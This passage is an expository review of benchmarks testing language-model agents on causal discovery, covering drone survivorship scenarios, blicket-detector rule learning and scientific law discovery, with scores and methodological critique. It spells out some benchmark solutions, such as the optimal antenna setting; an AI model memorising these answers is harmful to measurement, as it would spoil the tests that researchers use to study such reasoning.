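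Recording damage only on drones that return creates selection bias, because the records leave out every drone that was lost. Selection bias arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables under study. Some scenarios also contain a hidden confounder, an unrecorded cause of two recorded variables that makes them vary together although neither causes the other. The genetic material that Darwin overlooked is an example, since it shapes both parents and offspring. In both cases, a model built only from the recorded variables is incomplete.

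### An antenna that attracts enemies

In the antenna scenarios, storms occur on about 80% of missions and damage the antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help enemies detect and destroy the drone. A drone with a broken antenna is much harder to detect, so survivors tend to have broken antennas, and it is easy to conclude wrongly that the antenna should be strengthened.

Suppose that 100 drones fly and storms break the antennas on half of them. If enemies destroy 10% of the drones with broken antennas and 60% of the others, 45 drones return with broken antennas and 20 with working ones. The agent sees only the drones that return, and 69% of those have broken antennas, compared with 50% of the whole fleet.

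The game's formulas show how protection affects detection. After a storm with raw damage d, an antenna with protection x has health h = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d)). If h is above zero, the chance of detection is P + 0.75h/50, where P is a base rate. If h is zero, the antenna is broken and the chance is 0.3P. The table assumes d = 60 and P = 0.2.

| Antenna protection | Health after the storm | Chance of detection |
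|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 31% |
| 10 (the default) | 25 | 58% |
| 20 | 38 | 77% |

The best setting is therefore zero, at which about 82% of drones survive. In the flight records that agents usually receive at the start, however, drones with better-protected antennas survive more often, according to CausalGame's *Documentation*.

Chen and colleagues print one successful run and one failed run. In the successful one, gpt-oss-120b raised the antenna's protection to 20, and only 6 of 10 drones survived. Its hypothesis was that the antenna was causing detection. It lowered the protection to zero, and 17 of 20 survived. Its final design reached 82.5%. The hypothesis was correct, although chance alone could plausibly produce a gap between 6 of 10 and 17 of 20.

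In the failed run, MiMo-V2-Flash noticed that enemies had hit drones only when the wind was at or below 27 metres per second. Strong wind protects drones by breaking their antennas, but the agent concluded that the antenna was too weak for calm weather. It raised the antenna's protection from 5 to 15, and 9 of 20 drones survived. It then strengthened the camera and gun too, and 12 of 30 survived. It submitted an antenna setting of 10, scored 53.2%, and never tried zero. The agent's hypotheses all belonged to a class in which protection can only help, and no hypothesis in that class could explain its results.

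### Altitude that seems to cause losses

In the zone scenarios, an unseen mission zone determines both the drone's altitude, which the agent can see, and the level of electromagnetic interference, which it initially can't. Low zones have strong interference, which cuts communication and causes losses. Altitude therefore seems to be the cause of the losses. An agent may upgrade the engine so that drones can fly higher, but this doesn't reduce the interference. CausalGame takes the idea from William Farr's work on cholera, in which living at high altitude seemed to protect people, but the disease actually came from contaminated water lower down.

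The remedy is to add a shield and choose the signal filter from five add-on modules, of which the agent may pick only one. If the interference is e, the effective interference on the drone is e(1 − min(0.015s + r, 0.95)), where s is the shield's protection and r is 0.55 for the filter and 0 for the other modules. The chance of failure is 1.5 times the amount by which the effective interference exceeds 0.1. The table assumes e = 0.6.

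| Shield | Module | Remaining interference | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any other | 0.60 | 75% |
| 25 | Any other | 0.375 | 41% |
| 0 | Signal filter | 0.27 | 26% |
| 25 | Signal filter | 0.045 | 0% |
| 50 | Any other | 0.15 | 8% |

The last row shows a weakness of these scenarios. An agent can nearly solve them by setting the shield to its maximum, without knowing what the shield is for. Chen and colleagues tried a fixed design with every part set to 50, and it won four of the six zone scenarios with constant conditions, with about 78% survival.

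### Survival rates of 30 models

Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times in each of 14 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average survival rate, 68.0%, while they put the optimal rates at 78% to 85%. A win requires 75% survival in every scenario except weather noise, where it requires 55%. These results come from a corrected version of the evaluation, after they found and closed a leak.

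The single average hides large differences between scenarios. The next table groups their published scores.

| Scenarios | All 30 models | Claude Opus 4.5 | Stated optimum for the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna (6) | 72.0% | 79.0% | 82% |
| Zone, stable conditions (6) | 63.2% | 69.9% | 80% |
| Zone, changed conditions (1) | 32.7% | 31.2% | 80% |
| Weather noise (1) | 25.3% | 27.3% | 78% |

Without the last two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 would average 74.4%, so much of its apparent shortfall comes from two cases where conditions change between the experiments and the final test. In the weather-noise scenario, a protected antenna helps in storms but hurts in clear weather. Storms occur on 70% of exploratory missions and only 30% of final ones. If we ignore a small bonus for engine protection, an antenna setting of 30 gives 98% survival in storms and 2% in clear weather, which works out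 to 69% overall during exploration and 31% in the final test. The printed prompts do not mention that storms will become less common, so low scores here are weak evidence of poor causal reasoning.

The stated optima are also only approximate for individual scenarios. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% in one antenna scenario, above the 82% optimum given for the family.

More reasoning did not consistently improve scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 66.8% at its standard reasoning setting, 67.8% at high and 65.4% at extra high. A coding-agent framework did help, raising the average across five models from 60.5% in the standard agent loop to 67.4%. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now a generation old.

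### The cost of biased records

To measure the effect of selection bias, Chen and colleagues compared the basic antenna and zone scenarios with versions that draw a balanced sample of flights. Average survival rose from 63.8% to 72.5% with balanced sampling. The gain was 7.1 percentage points in the antenna scenario and 10.4 in the zone scenario.

In the balanced zone scenario, 28 of the 30 models scored between 70.5% and 73.5%. This narrow range suggests that most of them found the same partial solution, though Chen and colleagues do not report the models' designs.

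A third version of each scenario gives the agent no flight records. Survival averaged 67.8% in this version, four percentage points higher than with the biased records. The agents would have done better to ignore the biased records and rely on their own experiments.

### Explanations and their judges

A panel of three language models graded each run out of 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning. Agents earned those 11 points by identifying the true mechanism, explaining why the tempting correlation is misleading, and proposing a testable chain of causes. On each of these three criteria, 5% to 7% of runs received full credit, and 87% to 92% received none.

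The judges agreed only moderately on causal reasoning. Their intraclass correlation was between 0.61 and 0.64, compared with 0.85 to 0.89 on the other criteria. This statistic estimates the share of variation in the judges' average score that reflects real differences between runs. A value of 0.62 for an average of three judges implies about 0.35 for a single judge.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure to the many zeros, which leave little variation between runs for the judges to agree about. This explanation is statistically reasonable and supports the conclusion that most reports earned little credit, but it also means that the disagreement matters most for the few reports that earned some.

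Some of the zeros may be grading errors. In one of the three runs whose grades Chen and colleagues print in detail, a judge gave no credit on two causal criteria because it had no description of the true mechanism to compare with the agent's report. If this happened often, the figure of 5% to 7% is too low.

The causal grades seem to measure something useful. Among runs whose designs had 75% to 85% survival during exploration, survival in the final test rose by 3.0 points for those with causal credit and fell by 4.5 points for the others. Such a drop is expected when an agent simply picks the best of several small batches, because the best batch was probably also lucky.

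### What agents changed between deployments

Chen and colleagues also examined the designs that agents deployed in 504 runs of the antenna scenarios, an analysis that required no judge. In 74.4% of the runs, the agent tried at most two values for at least one part. In 12.5%, it lowered the antenna's protection but stopped between 6 and 10. In 9.7%, it tried an antenna setting of 5 or less, within the right range, but submitted 10 or more. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 observed 70% survival at a setting of 5 and then submitted 10.

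The 74.4% is weaker evidence of poor experimentation than it may seem, because it includes agents that ran properly controlled experiments, such as varying only the antenna while holding the other six parts constant. The 9.7% is more worrying, although small batches could excuse some of these runs too. A batch of 20 drones measures survival with a standard error of about 11 points, so a good setting can easily look mediocre in a single batch.

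A better plan would have tested all seven parts at once. The agent could have used eight designs, setting each part high in four and low in the other four, in combinations that keep the parts' effects separate. Testing 20 drones of each design would have let it compare the 80 drones that had a given part set high to the 80 that had it set low, with a standard error of about 8 points. That would have left 40 drones and two deployments to confirm the result. This plan is not from Chen and colleagues, and it assumes that the parts' effects roughly add up.

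### Controlled comparisons under a hidden cause

The agent can find a good design without imagining storms, signals or interference. It sets the antenna, shield and module itself, and the simulator draws the weather and zone independently of those choices. Two large batches that differ only in the antenna therefore face about the same mix of weather, so the difference in their survival measures the antenna's effect. Chen and colleagues also say that an agent can reach the best design through systematic experiments alone. The exceptions are the two scenarios with changed conditions.

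Explaining the result takes more imagination, but the agents had help. Their prompt included a warning that some environmental data were hidden and the question of whether more protection always improves survival. They could also ask the simulator, in ordinary language, about hidden variables. As with the assays in UNSATZ, the poor explanations therefore show that most agents failed to work out what the hidden variable did, not that an agent would never think of one.

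### Holding the other candidates fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, November 2026) tests experimental control when no variable is hidden. The agent receives a list of variables with meaningless names and must find which ones directly affect an outcome Y. It has a budget for passive observations and for experiments that set variables to chosen values.

Suppose X₁ affects X₂ with strength 2, X₂ affects Y with strength 3, and X₁ has no direct effect on Y. Raising X₁ by 1 raises Y by 6, so X₁ looks like a direct cause. But if the agent holds X₂ fixed while raising X₁, Y does not change. An experiment that lets X₂ vary can't distinguish a direct cause from an indirect one, however many samples the agent collects.

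Agents often failed to hold the other candidate causes fixed when testing one. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ready-made data for 15 systems. It identified exactly the right causes in 14 systems when the data came from controlled experiments, and in nine when the data came from uncontrolled ones. When the model chose its own experiments, a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but even then it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of runs. With the larger budget it tested every candidate, and most of its remaining errors came from testing them without holding the others fixed.

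Liu and colleagues trace 94.4% of the errors they could classify in linear systems to experimental design. That share depends heavily on their rule for classifying errors, which ignores anything an agent could have learned from passive observations. When they ran the appropriate regression on the observations each agent had bought and credited the agent with the answer, the share due to experimental design fell from 94.0% to 31.3% among runs with the necessary data. In 65.0% of cases, the agent had enough evidence but did not reach the right answer. Most of the errors came from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results show weak experimentation and weak analysis, but not a failure to imagine the right variables, because every variable was on the list.

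Instructions improved how the models experimented more than how often they found the right causes. When given a written five-step procedure, three models went from running no controlled experiments to running between 2.7 and 4.5 per run, but they found exactly the right causes in only 87%, 73% and 40% of runs. GPT-6 Astra ran controlled experiments without being told to and succeeded in all of its runs.

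Other tests point to similar weaknesses in procedure. The tasks in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) also had no hidden causes, yet a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions recovered causal links better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 did. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that stopping too early is a major weakness and that checking for consistency reduces it.

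### Newer models and harder repairs

Newer models control their experiments better but still fail on some structures. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave agents 15 experiments to repair simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, with about 25 adjustable controls. In 94% of runs, GPT-6 Astra ran a test that changed only a control acting on the true cause, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 59%. The table gives success rates for six of the nine structures, where success means achieving at least 90% of the best possible improvement.

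| Feature of the system | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden cause that only one setting can reach | 65% | 83% | 61% |
| Records filtered by a selection process | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| Correlation that points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| Two controls that work mainly together | 3% | 61% | 50% |
| Two independent causes of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| Treatment that helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

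The figures for the two GPT models rest on six systems per structure, with three runs each, so 6% is a single success.

Agents usually repaired the system when a single setting could reach the hidden cause, so the hidden cause was not itself the main obstacle. A short script ranked controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. It proposed no hidden variables, yet it repaired 51% of all systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. Agents could also repair a system without understanding it, since only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal account.

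Controlled tests of one setting at a time were not enough when the repair needed several parts. Rule-learning experiments with two joint causes study a simpler version of this problem. In the subgroup systems, the agent had to choose treatment based on a measured marker and also fix a second cause. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right subgroup policy in three of its 60 runs on these systems, but failed to fix the second cause each time.

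## Machines that need two causes at once

Psychologists study joint causes with a much simpler system, the blicket detector, a machine that lights up when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so a learner has to find them by trying objects on the machine. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the task in 2000 to study how young children learn about causes, and researchers now give text versions to language-model agents.

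The machine usually follows one of two rules. Under an OR rule, any single blicket turns it on, while under an AND rule, it turns on only when all the blickets, typically two, are placed on it together.

### Testing objects one at a time

Suppose there are four objects and that A and B are the blickets.

| Objects on the machine | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | On | Off |
| B alone | On | Off |
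| C alone | Off | Off |
| D alone | Off | Off |
| All except A | On | Off |
| All except B | On | Off |
| All except C | On | On |
| All except D | On | On |

There are 16 possible sets of blickets and two rules, so the learner starts with 32 explanations. If the rule is OR, testing each object alone leaves only the correct explanation. If the rule is AND, the machine stays dark in all four tests and 13 explanations survive: 11 AND rules that need two or more objects, and "no blickets" under either rule. A learner who considers only OR rules has one explanation left, that none of the objects is a blicket. This explanation fits all the evidence so far, so the learner has no reason to try a pair.

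An AND machine is easier to work out than an OR machine if the learner tests every set of three objects. Under the AND rule, the machine stays dark when A or B is missing and lights when C or D is missing, so four tests identify both the rule and the blickets. Under the OR rule, it lights every time because at least one blicket is always present. AND rules are therefore harder only for a learner who starts with single objects.

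### Beliefs about which kinds of rule are possible

An overhypothesis is a belief about which kinds of hypothesis are possible or likely, such as the belief that machines like this respond to single objects. In *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) argue that nobody could learn from examples without such constraints. They argue that some must be innate, but that people can learn others from experience.

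One experiment measures this kind of belief directly by first showing participants a machine that clearly follows an OR rule, clearly follows an AND rule, or could follow either. Participants then see new objects on the same machine. Neither A nor B turns it on alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tests C alone. Either C is the only blicket, or A and C are both blickets under an AND rule. Both explanations predict the events equally well, so whether a participant calls A a blicket depends on which rule they expect.

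*Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* reports that both children and adults initially think an AND rule, which requires two causes at once, is less likely than an OR rule. After seeing evidence for an OR rule, children and adults do equally well on the new objects. After seeing evidence for an AND rule, children are much better than adults at choosing the right combination. Researchers found the same pattern among low-income children and adults in Peru. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* interprets the difference as a sign that children rely less on prior assumptions and more on current evidence.

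### Language models with the adult preference

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that language-model agents showed the adults' preference in a text version of the task. The agents, which used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, reliably identified OR rules but struggled with AND rules. The gap persisted across model families, model sizes and prompting methods. In the experiment with ambiguous evidence, the models' answers resembled those of adults, not children. Every model saw the same events in that experiment, so a poor choice of tests can't explain the answers. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the preference from human writing.

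One of their printed runs has three objects, two of which are blickets under an AND rule. The agent added the objects one by one, and the machine lit when it added the third. A learner who expected an OR rule would have concluded at that point that the third object was the only blicket. The agent then removed the first object, and the machine stayed on. When it removed the second, the machine turned off, even though the third was still on it. These five moves ruled out every explanation except the correct one, and the agent's other five moves only confirmed it.

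To reduce the bias, GX-Chen and colleagues had the language model propose many hypotheses, removed duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. They then told the agent to choose tests that would eliminate as many of these hypotheses as possible. In a version with eight objects, agents with enough distinct hypotheses did as well on AND rules as on OR rules.

This method can help only if the model sometimes proposes the right class. If one in 20 of its proposals were an AND rule, 20 independent proposals would include none about 36% of the time, and 100 would include none about 0.6% of the time.

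### Adults and models that choose their own tests

In most experiments that found adults poor at AND rules, participants watched a fixed series of events. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults choose their own tests. Two of the four objects worked, and participants learned what the two possible rules were only after testing. Six language models did the same task. Success required identifying both the rule and exactly which objects worked.

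| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Every learner did worse on the AND rule, but GPT-5 did only slightly worse and still beat the average adult. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally scored below the top human participants, but they defined that group as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten it. The models' counts are also less informative than they look, because each model was tested on only six arrangements per rule, and the four runs of each arrangement used a setting that makes replies nearly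 identical.

Adults averaged 9.6 tests under the AND rule and 6.4 under the OR rule. Samiei and colleagues explain that when A and B light the machine together, the cause could be A, B or the combination. But the number of tests needed also depends on where people begin. Adults typically started with single objects and moved gradually to pairs. A learner who tests each object alone, then every set of three if nothing happens, needs four tests for the OR rule and eight for the AND rule. Starting with sets of three would reverse those numbers.

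Many of the adults who failed on the AND rule seem to have stopped too soon. Those who succeeded ran 11.2 tests on average. Since the average for all 51 was 9.6, the 17 who failed must have averaged only about six, roughly as many as people used for the easier rule. Four objects give only 15 combinations, so a patient learner could test them all.

Adults did worse, however, when they had not chosen the tests they saw. Another group of adults each watched one active participant's tests and results. Under the AND rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A third group proposed tests but were shown the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded.

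Instructions can also improve a model's choice of tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used four or eight objects and added a third rule, XOR, under which a second blicket can turn the machine off again. To counter the habit of testing only cases that fit the current guess, they told models to pick a property of their previous test and reverse it. The success rate of Qwen3-32B with reasoning rose from 57% to 86%, and four other reasoning models improved by 2 to 11 percentage points. Models without reasoning did not consistently improve. The published success rates combine all three rules, so they don't show whether the gap between AND and OR narrowed.

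### When no fixed rule is right

A learner who moves from an OR rule to an AND rule changes beliefs within a fixed set of rules. Even if the learner initially gives AND rules a probability of only 1%, a few tests can raise this to certainty, because no OR rule can explain a machine that A and B activate together but not alone. But evidence can't raise the probability of a rule outside the set.

Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, built a task in which the set of hypotheses becomes inadequate. There are five objects, and the machine initially needs A and B together to activate. After a fixed number of activations, usually three, the rule changes without warning. C alone then works in the easy version, while the hard version requires C, D and E together.

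The agent knows from its instructions that the rule may be OR or AND, but not that it may change. Five objects and two rules give 64 explanations. When A and B together stop activating the machine, all 64 fail, because no fixed rule gives different results for the same objects. The agent has to add a new kind of explanation, such as a rule that changes, a machine that works only some of the time, or an effect of the order in which objects are placed. As with Mercury's orbit, the contradiction shows that the current explanations are wrong but doesn't determine what to add.

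### A plan and a set of monitors

Alderete and colleagues tested three agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base agent had only the task description. Another agent also had a context graph, which is a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate hypotheses and verify the answer. Each stage has a goal, guidelines and a list of permitted next stages.

The last agent had the graph plus four "dynamic behaviors", monitors that can add stages to the plan during a run. They check for a machine that never lights, effects of order, unreliable activation and a change of rule. The rule-change monitor starts after ten actions. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the last five messages and rates from 0 to 10 how strongly they indicate that a reliable rule has stopped working. If the rating is 6 or higher, the program adds a stage to investigate rule changes and tells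 the agent that the rule appears to have changed. Each monitor can trigger once per run.

All three agents solved every run in which an ordinary OR or AND rule stayed fixed. The table shows results for the hard version of the changing rule, with 50 runs per agent.

| Outcome | Base agent | With graph | With graph and monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the change, counted as correct | 13 | 3 | 4 |
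| Stopped at the activation that triggered the change, wrong | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Obtained further activations, correct | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Obtained further activations, wrong | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Total correct | 35 (70%) | 34 (68%) | 45 (90%) |

Among runs with further activations, adding the graph raised accuracy from 73% to 94%, and then adding the monitors raised it only to 95%, so the graph supplied nearly all of the gain. The base agent failed in eight of these runs, and each time it named all five objects as blickets. A learner could reach that answer by lighting the machine with everything on it and then stopping. Removing each object in turn would have identified the three that mattered.

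Agents with the graph also explored more, so they triggered the change more often, but in 28% of runs they then submitted the old answer. Adding the monitors cut this to 6%. Alderete and colleagues conclude that the graph improves reasoning about the new rule and the monitors stop the agent from submitting too early.

### How much the scaffold explains

The full scaffold made little difference in the easy version. Across 110 runs per agent, the base agent was correct in 87%, the agent with the graph in 77%, and the agent with both components in 89%. When the change came after five activations instead of three, the base agent explored least and scored highest, with 100% against the fully scaffolded agent's 84%. The base agent had stopped before the change in 47 of its 50 runs.

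Agents adapted without the rule-change monitor in 22 of 30 runs with no scaffold and in 31 of 33 with the graph alone. Alderete and colleagues call the monitor necessary for adapting because it had fired before every successful adaptation by the fully scaffolded agent. But a monitor that detects the same contradiction as the agent will fire before most successes, whether or not the agent needs it.

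It is less clear how the monitors prevented early submissions. If an agent had seen nothing after the change, the rule-change monitor had no failure to detect. But Alderete and colleagues sorted runs by the number of activations, so some of the agents that stopped early may have seen A and B fail and submitted them anyway, and a notification could have helped those agents.

The monitors did not help with the other changes to the set of rules. When the correct pair lit the machine only 70% of the time, the three agents scored between 73% and 77%. The relevant monitor fired in 77% of runs, but an agent that knows the machine is unreliable still has to identify the blickets. The correct pair fails twice in a row 9% of the time, so the agent has to repeat tests and weigh the results. When order mattered, the fully scaffolded agent solved 30% of runs and the base agent 20%, a difference that could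 easily be due to chance.

People wrote all four monitors in advance, including one for each kind of change in the experiment. The agent's set of rules grew during a run, but only by adding ideas the designers had already supplied. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge this and say their experiments test selection among prepared overhypotheses, not the invention of new ones. They also developed the scaffold and the task together over many rounds, and adopted the measure based on further activations after seeing early results.

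An agent that learned in one run that rules can change might expect changes in the next, but these agents kept no memory between runs. Even with memory, current models may transfer such lessons poorly. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) reports that people apply abstract causal patterns to new situations after very little exposure, while how language and vision-language models transfer them depends on the concrete setting.

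### A complete list of rules

With only 32 or 64 possible explanations, an evaluator can work out exactly which ones remain after each test. The evaluator can then tell whether an agent lacks evidence or has enough and draws the wrong conclusion, and can also measure the agent's preference for one class over another when the evidence fits both equally well. In UNSATZ, Ji and colleagues could check whether the true form fitted an agent's data, but not list every rival form that also fitted.

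The right class is also much easier to think of here than in three_species or dark_matter, because AND is an everyday idea and many models have probably been trained on the task. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a public collection of training tasks for reasoning models, includes blicket puzzles. Samiei and colleagues renamed the objects "nexioms" to make the task less familiar to people, but this does not hide the structure from a model trained on such puzzles.

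The two studies also gave their agents different instructions. GX-Chen and colleagues told agents only that the machine followed "some hidden rule", and their agents struggled with AND rules. Alderete and colleagues described both rules, and their agents identified a fixed AND rule every time. The second group also used a newer model, so we can't tell from these results how much naming the rules helped. Testing the same model with each set of instructions would measure that.

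Some recent models still have difficulty with joint causes in larger systems, such as those in ACED. Four objects form only six pairs, but ACED's 25 or so controls form about 300, far more than an agent can test in 15 experiments. The agent therefore has to suspect a joint cause early enough to change several controls at once.

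## Real datasets, where the true form is not known

Most real measurements come without a known true model, unlike data from a blicket machine or a simulated world. An evaluator can still check how well a proposed law predicts new data and whether it obeys constraints that scientists accept, but neither check establishes that the law's form is right.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built a benchmark of this kind, SciLaws-Bench. Its 118 problems draw on 381 papers in six disciplines. The data points, about eight million in total, are mostly experimental measurements and observations, with some simulation outputs. Every problem comes with at least one published formula that predicts better than a naive baseline.

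### Published formulas as the standard

In the part that uses existing data, SciLaws-Real, an agent gets the training data, a description of each variable and 30 turns in which to run Python code and submit a formula. Huang and colleagues then test the formula on held-out data, which may cover a wider range, a later period or different conditions. For most problems the fit score is

1 − (error of the submitted formula) / (2 × error of the best published formula)

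and a negative result counts as zero. A formula that ties with the best published one scores 0.5, and a perfect predictor scores 1.

Scientific validity gets a separate score. GPT-5.4-mini, a language model that can run code, checks the formula against requirements from the literature, such as that a quantity never becomes negative. The score is the share of requirements the formula meets, or zero if the formula contains a hidden lookup table or too many constants. On a sample of these checks, the model agreed with five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

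The other part, SciLaws-Parallel, replaces the data with a simulator. Its hidden law is a new variant of a published formula, and the agent chooses which inputs to measure. The structure score is 0.5 for recovering the published form and 1 for recovering the whole hidden law.

| Model | Fit, existing data | Validity, existing data | Structure, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
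| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

On average, GPT-6 roughly matched the best published formulas. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is statistically clear only for structure. In the simulated problems, GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law 42% of the time.

How well a formula fit the data was a poor guide to its validity. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more valid in 53.6% of pairs (counting ties as half), where 50% would mean no relation. On a problem about how gold nuclei capture neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit, but its formula included a second resonance peak that the data do not contain. The validity score's requirements come from the existing literature, so a correct law that contradicts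 the literature could score lower.

Memory explains some of the results. Without seeing any data, the models reproduced the best published formula in 31.7% of cases. On the 11 problems whose published formula every model could recall, the models beat that formula 12% of the time, compared with 36% on the 46 problems whose formula none could recall. This gap may instead arise because well-known formulas are harder to improve on.

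### Groups that the agent is told about

In 52 of the problems, one law must hold across several groups, such as different materials, while some of its constants differ between them. Huang and colleagues hold back whole groups for the test. They fit those constants to part of each new group's data and score the law's predictions on the rest. In a problem about how crystals bend light, the agent sees 11 crystals and the test uses three others.

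These problems resemble the two-slope example, but they do not test whether an agent would notice the differences between groups unprompted. The instructions state that the data come in groups and ask for one form with a few constants refitted for each group. The data include group labels, and the submission format has a place for the group constants. In both grouped runs that Huang and colleagues print, the rules also forbid fitted constants shared by all groups, so the agent does not have to decide which constants vary. The same data would test whether an agent notices the differences if the group label were presented as an ordinary column and the instructions did not mention groups.

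With the notice, GPT-5.5 handled the groups well in a problem about how much carbon dioxide a material adsorbs at pressure P. It had 799 readings in 42 groups and fitted four standard curves to each group separately. The average error was 0.26 for the Langmuir curve, qbP/(1 + bP), and 0.11 for the Tóth curve, qbP/(1 + (bP)^t)^(1/t), which reduces to Langmuir's when t = 1. GPT-5.5 submitted the Tóth curve, whose error on new groups was about 7% below that of the best published formula.

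### Better laws found than submitted

Huang and colleagues also reran the agents' fitting code for the 66 ungrouped problems in SciLaws-Real and used the held-out data to score each law the agents had tried. For GPT-5.4-mini, the best candidate in a run beat the submitted law by an average of 0.14 in fit score, which corresponds to 28% of the best published formula's error. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was only 0.03 to 0.04.

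Part of any such gap is hindsight. The gap cannot be negative, because the submitted law is one of the candidates, and an agent that tries many laws will often have tried one that happens to fit the held-out data better. The training data may give little basis for choosing between candidates. In a problem about the proton's electric charge, GPT-5.4-mini fitted several formulas that all had a training error of about 0.012, but their predictions at the far end of the test range ran from 0.09 to 1.02. Only knowledge of physics could have guided the choice. GPT-5.4-mini's submission scored 0.44, and eight of the fourteen models scored zero.

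The better candidate may also belong to the same class as the submitted law. Huang and colleagues scored predictions, so two laws of the same form could score differently because their constants differ.

In one printed run, an agent dropped the right class after fitting it. The task was the simulated version of the Keeling curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958, and the hidden law was a constant plus an exponential. GPT-5.5 fitted both this form and a quadratic, then submitted the quadratic and scored 0.25 for structure.

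The agent had some excuse for this choice, because the two forms are hard to tell apart over the available years. The closest exponential differs from the submitted quadratic by at most about 1.4 parts per million between 1958 and 2026, while the total rise is about 113. This difference is a rough calculation from the submitted coefficients and does not appear in the study. Both forms have three constants, so simplicity does not favour either. The simulator also replaces any date outside those years with the nearest date in the range, so the agent could not check later dates, where the curves separate. It could still have taken more readings near the two ends of the range, since it had used only seven of its ten permitted rounds.

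### Choosing among finished laws

A second experiment tested selection directly. GPT-5.4-mini solved every SciLaws-Real problem 20 times, then chose one formula as the best from each batch of five, using the training data but no test scores. For 60% of its choices, another formula in the batch was at least as good on both fit and validity and better on one of them, so a trade-off between the two can't explain these choices.

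The 60% figure needs to be compared with the rate for random choice. A selector picking at random from five formulas would make such a choice 54% of the time if the two scores were unrelated and never tied, and 80% of the time if the scores always agreed. Ties between formulas complicate the comparison, and Huang and colleagues do not report a rate for random choice. The result suggests that GPT-5.4-mini was poor at choosing among its own formulas, perhaps little better than chance. It is not evidence about GPT-6, which has a much smaller gap between its candidates and its submissions.

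Like the discarded couplings in three_species, these findings make it harder to conclude from a wrong submission that the agent never considered the right form. But the small gaps for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 mean that the leading models rarely discarded a law that predicted much better than the one they submitted. They may still have discarded the right form in cases like the Keeling curve, where it predicts no better than a wrong one.

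Comparing every candidate in SciLaws-Parallel with the hidden law would show how often that happens, but Huang and colleagues scored candidates only on existing data. In one simulated problem, about how much light a solution absorbs, all fourteen models recovered the published formula but none recovered the full hidden law. Huang and colleagues do not report whether any model tried the missing term.

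*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents raw measurements of single cells and asked for conclusions that the evaluators had reproduced from the same data. The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, passed 25.4% of its runs. Here too, agents often got the intermediate steps right and then submitted a familiar conclusion. In melanoma tasks, for instance, they chose immune cells with well-known markers of exhaustion as the most reactive to the tumour, although the task required evidence of physical contact with tumour cells and of shared ancestry among the immune cells.

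### Football teams with their own home advantage

*AutoStan*, a small study by Dürr (2026), includes a real dataset in which an agent allowed for differences between groups without being explicitly told to. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote statistical models, saw how well each predicted held-out data, and kept or reverted each change. The data were match results from the 2024/25 season of the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, which has 18 teams.

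The agent's first model gave every team its own attacking and defensive strength. The agent then added hierarchical priors, which pull each team's estimates toward the league average by an amount that depends on the data. Later it gave each team its own home advantage.

The evidence for that last step is weak, because it improved the average log score per goal count by only 0.003. Over all 612 goal counts in a season, two for each match, that improvement would give a likelihood ratio of only about 6, and the held-out matches were just part of the season. The agent had also consulted the same held-out matches after every revision. Nobody knows the true model, so it remains unclear whether the teams' home advantages really differ.

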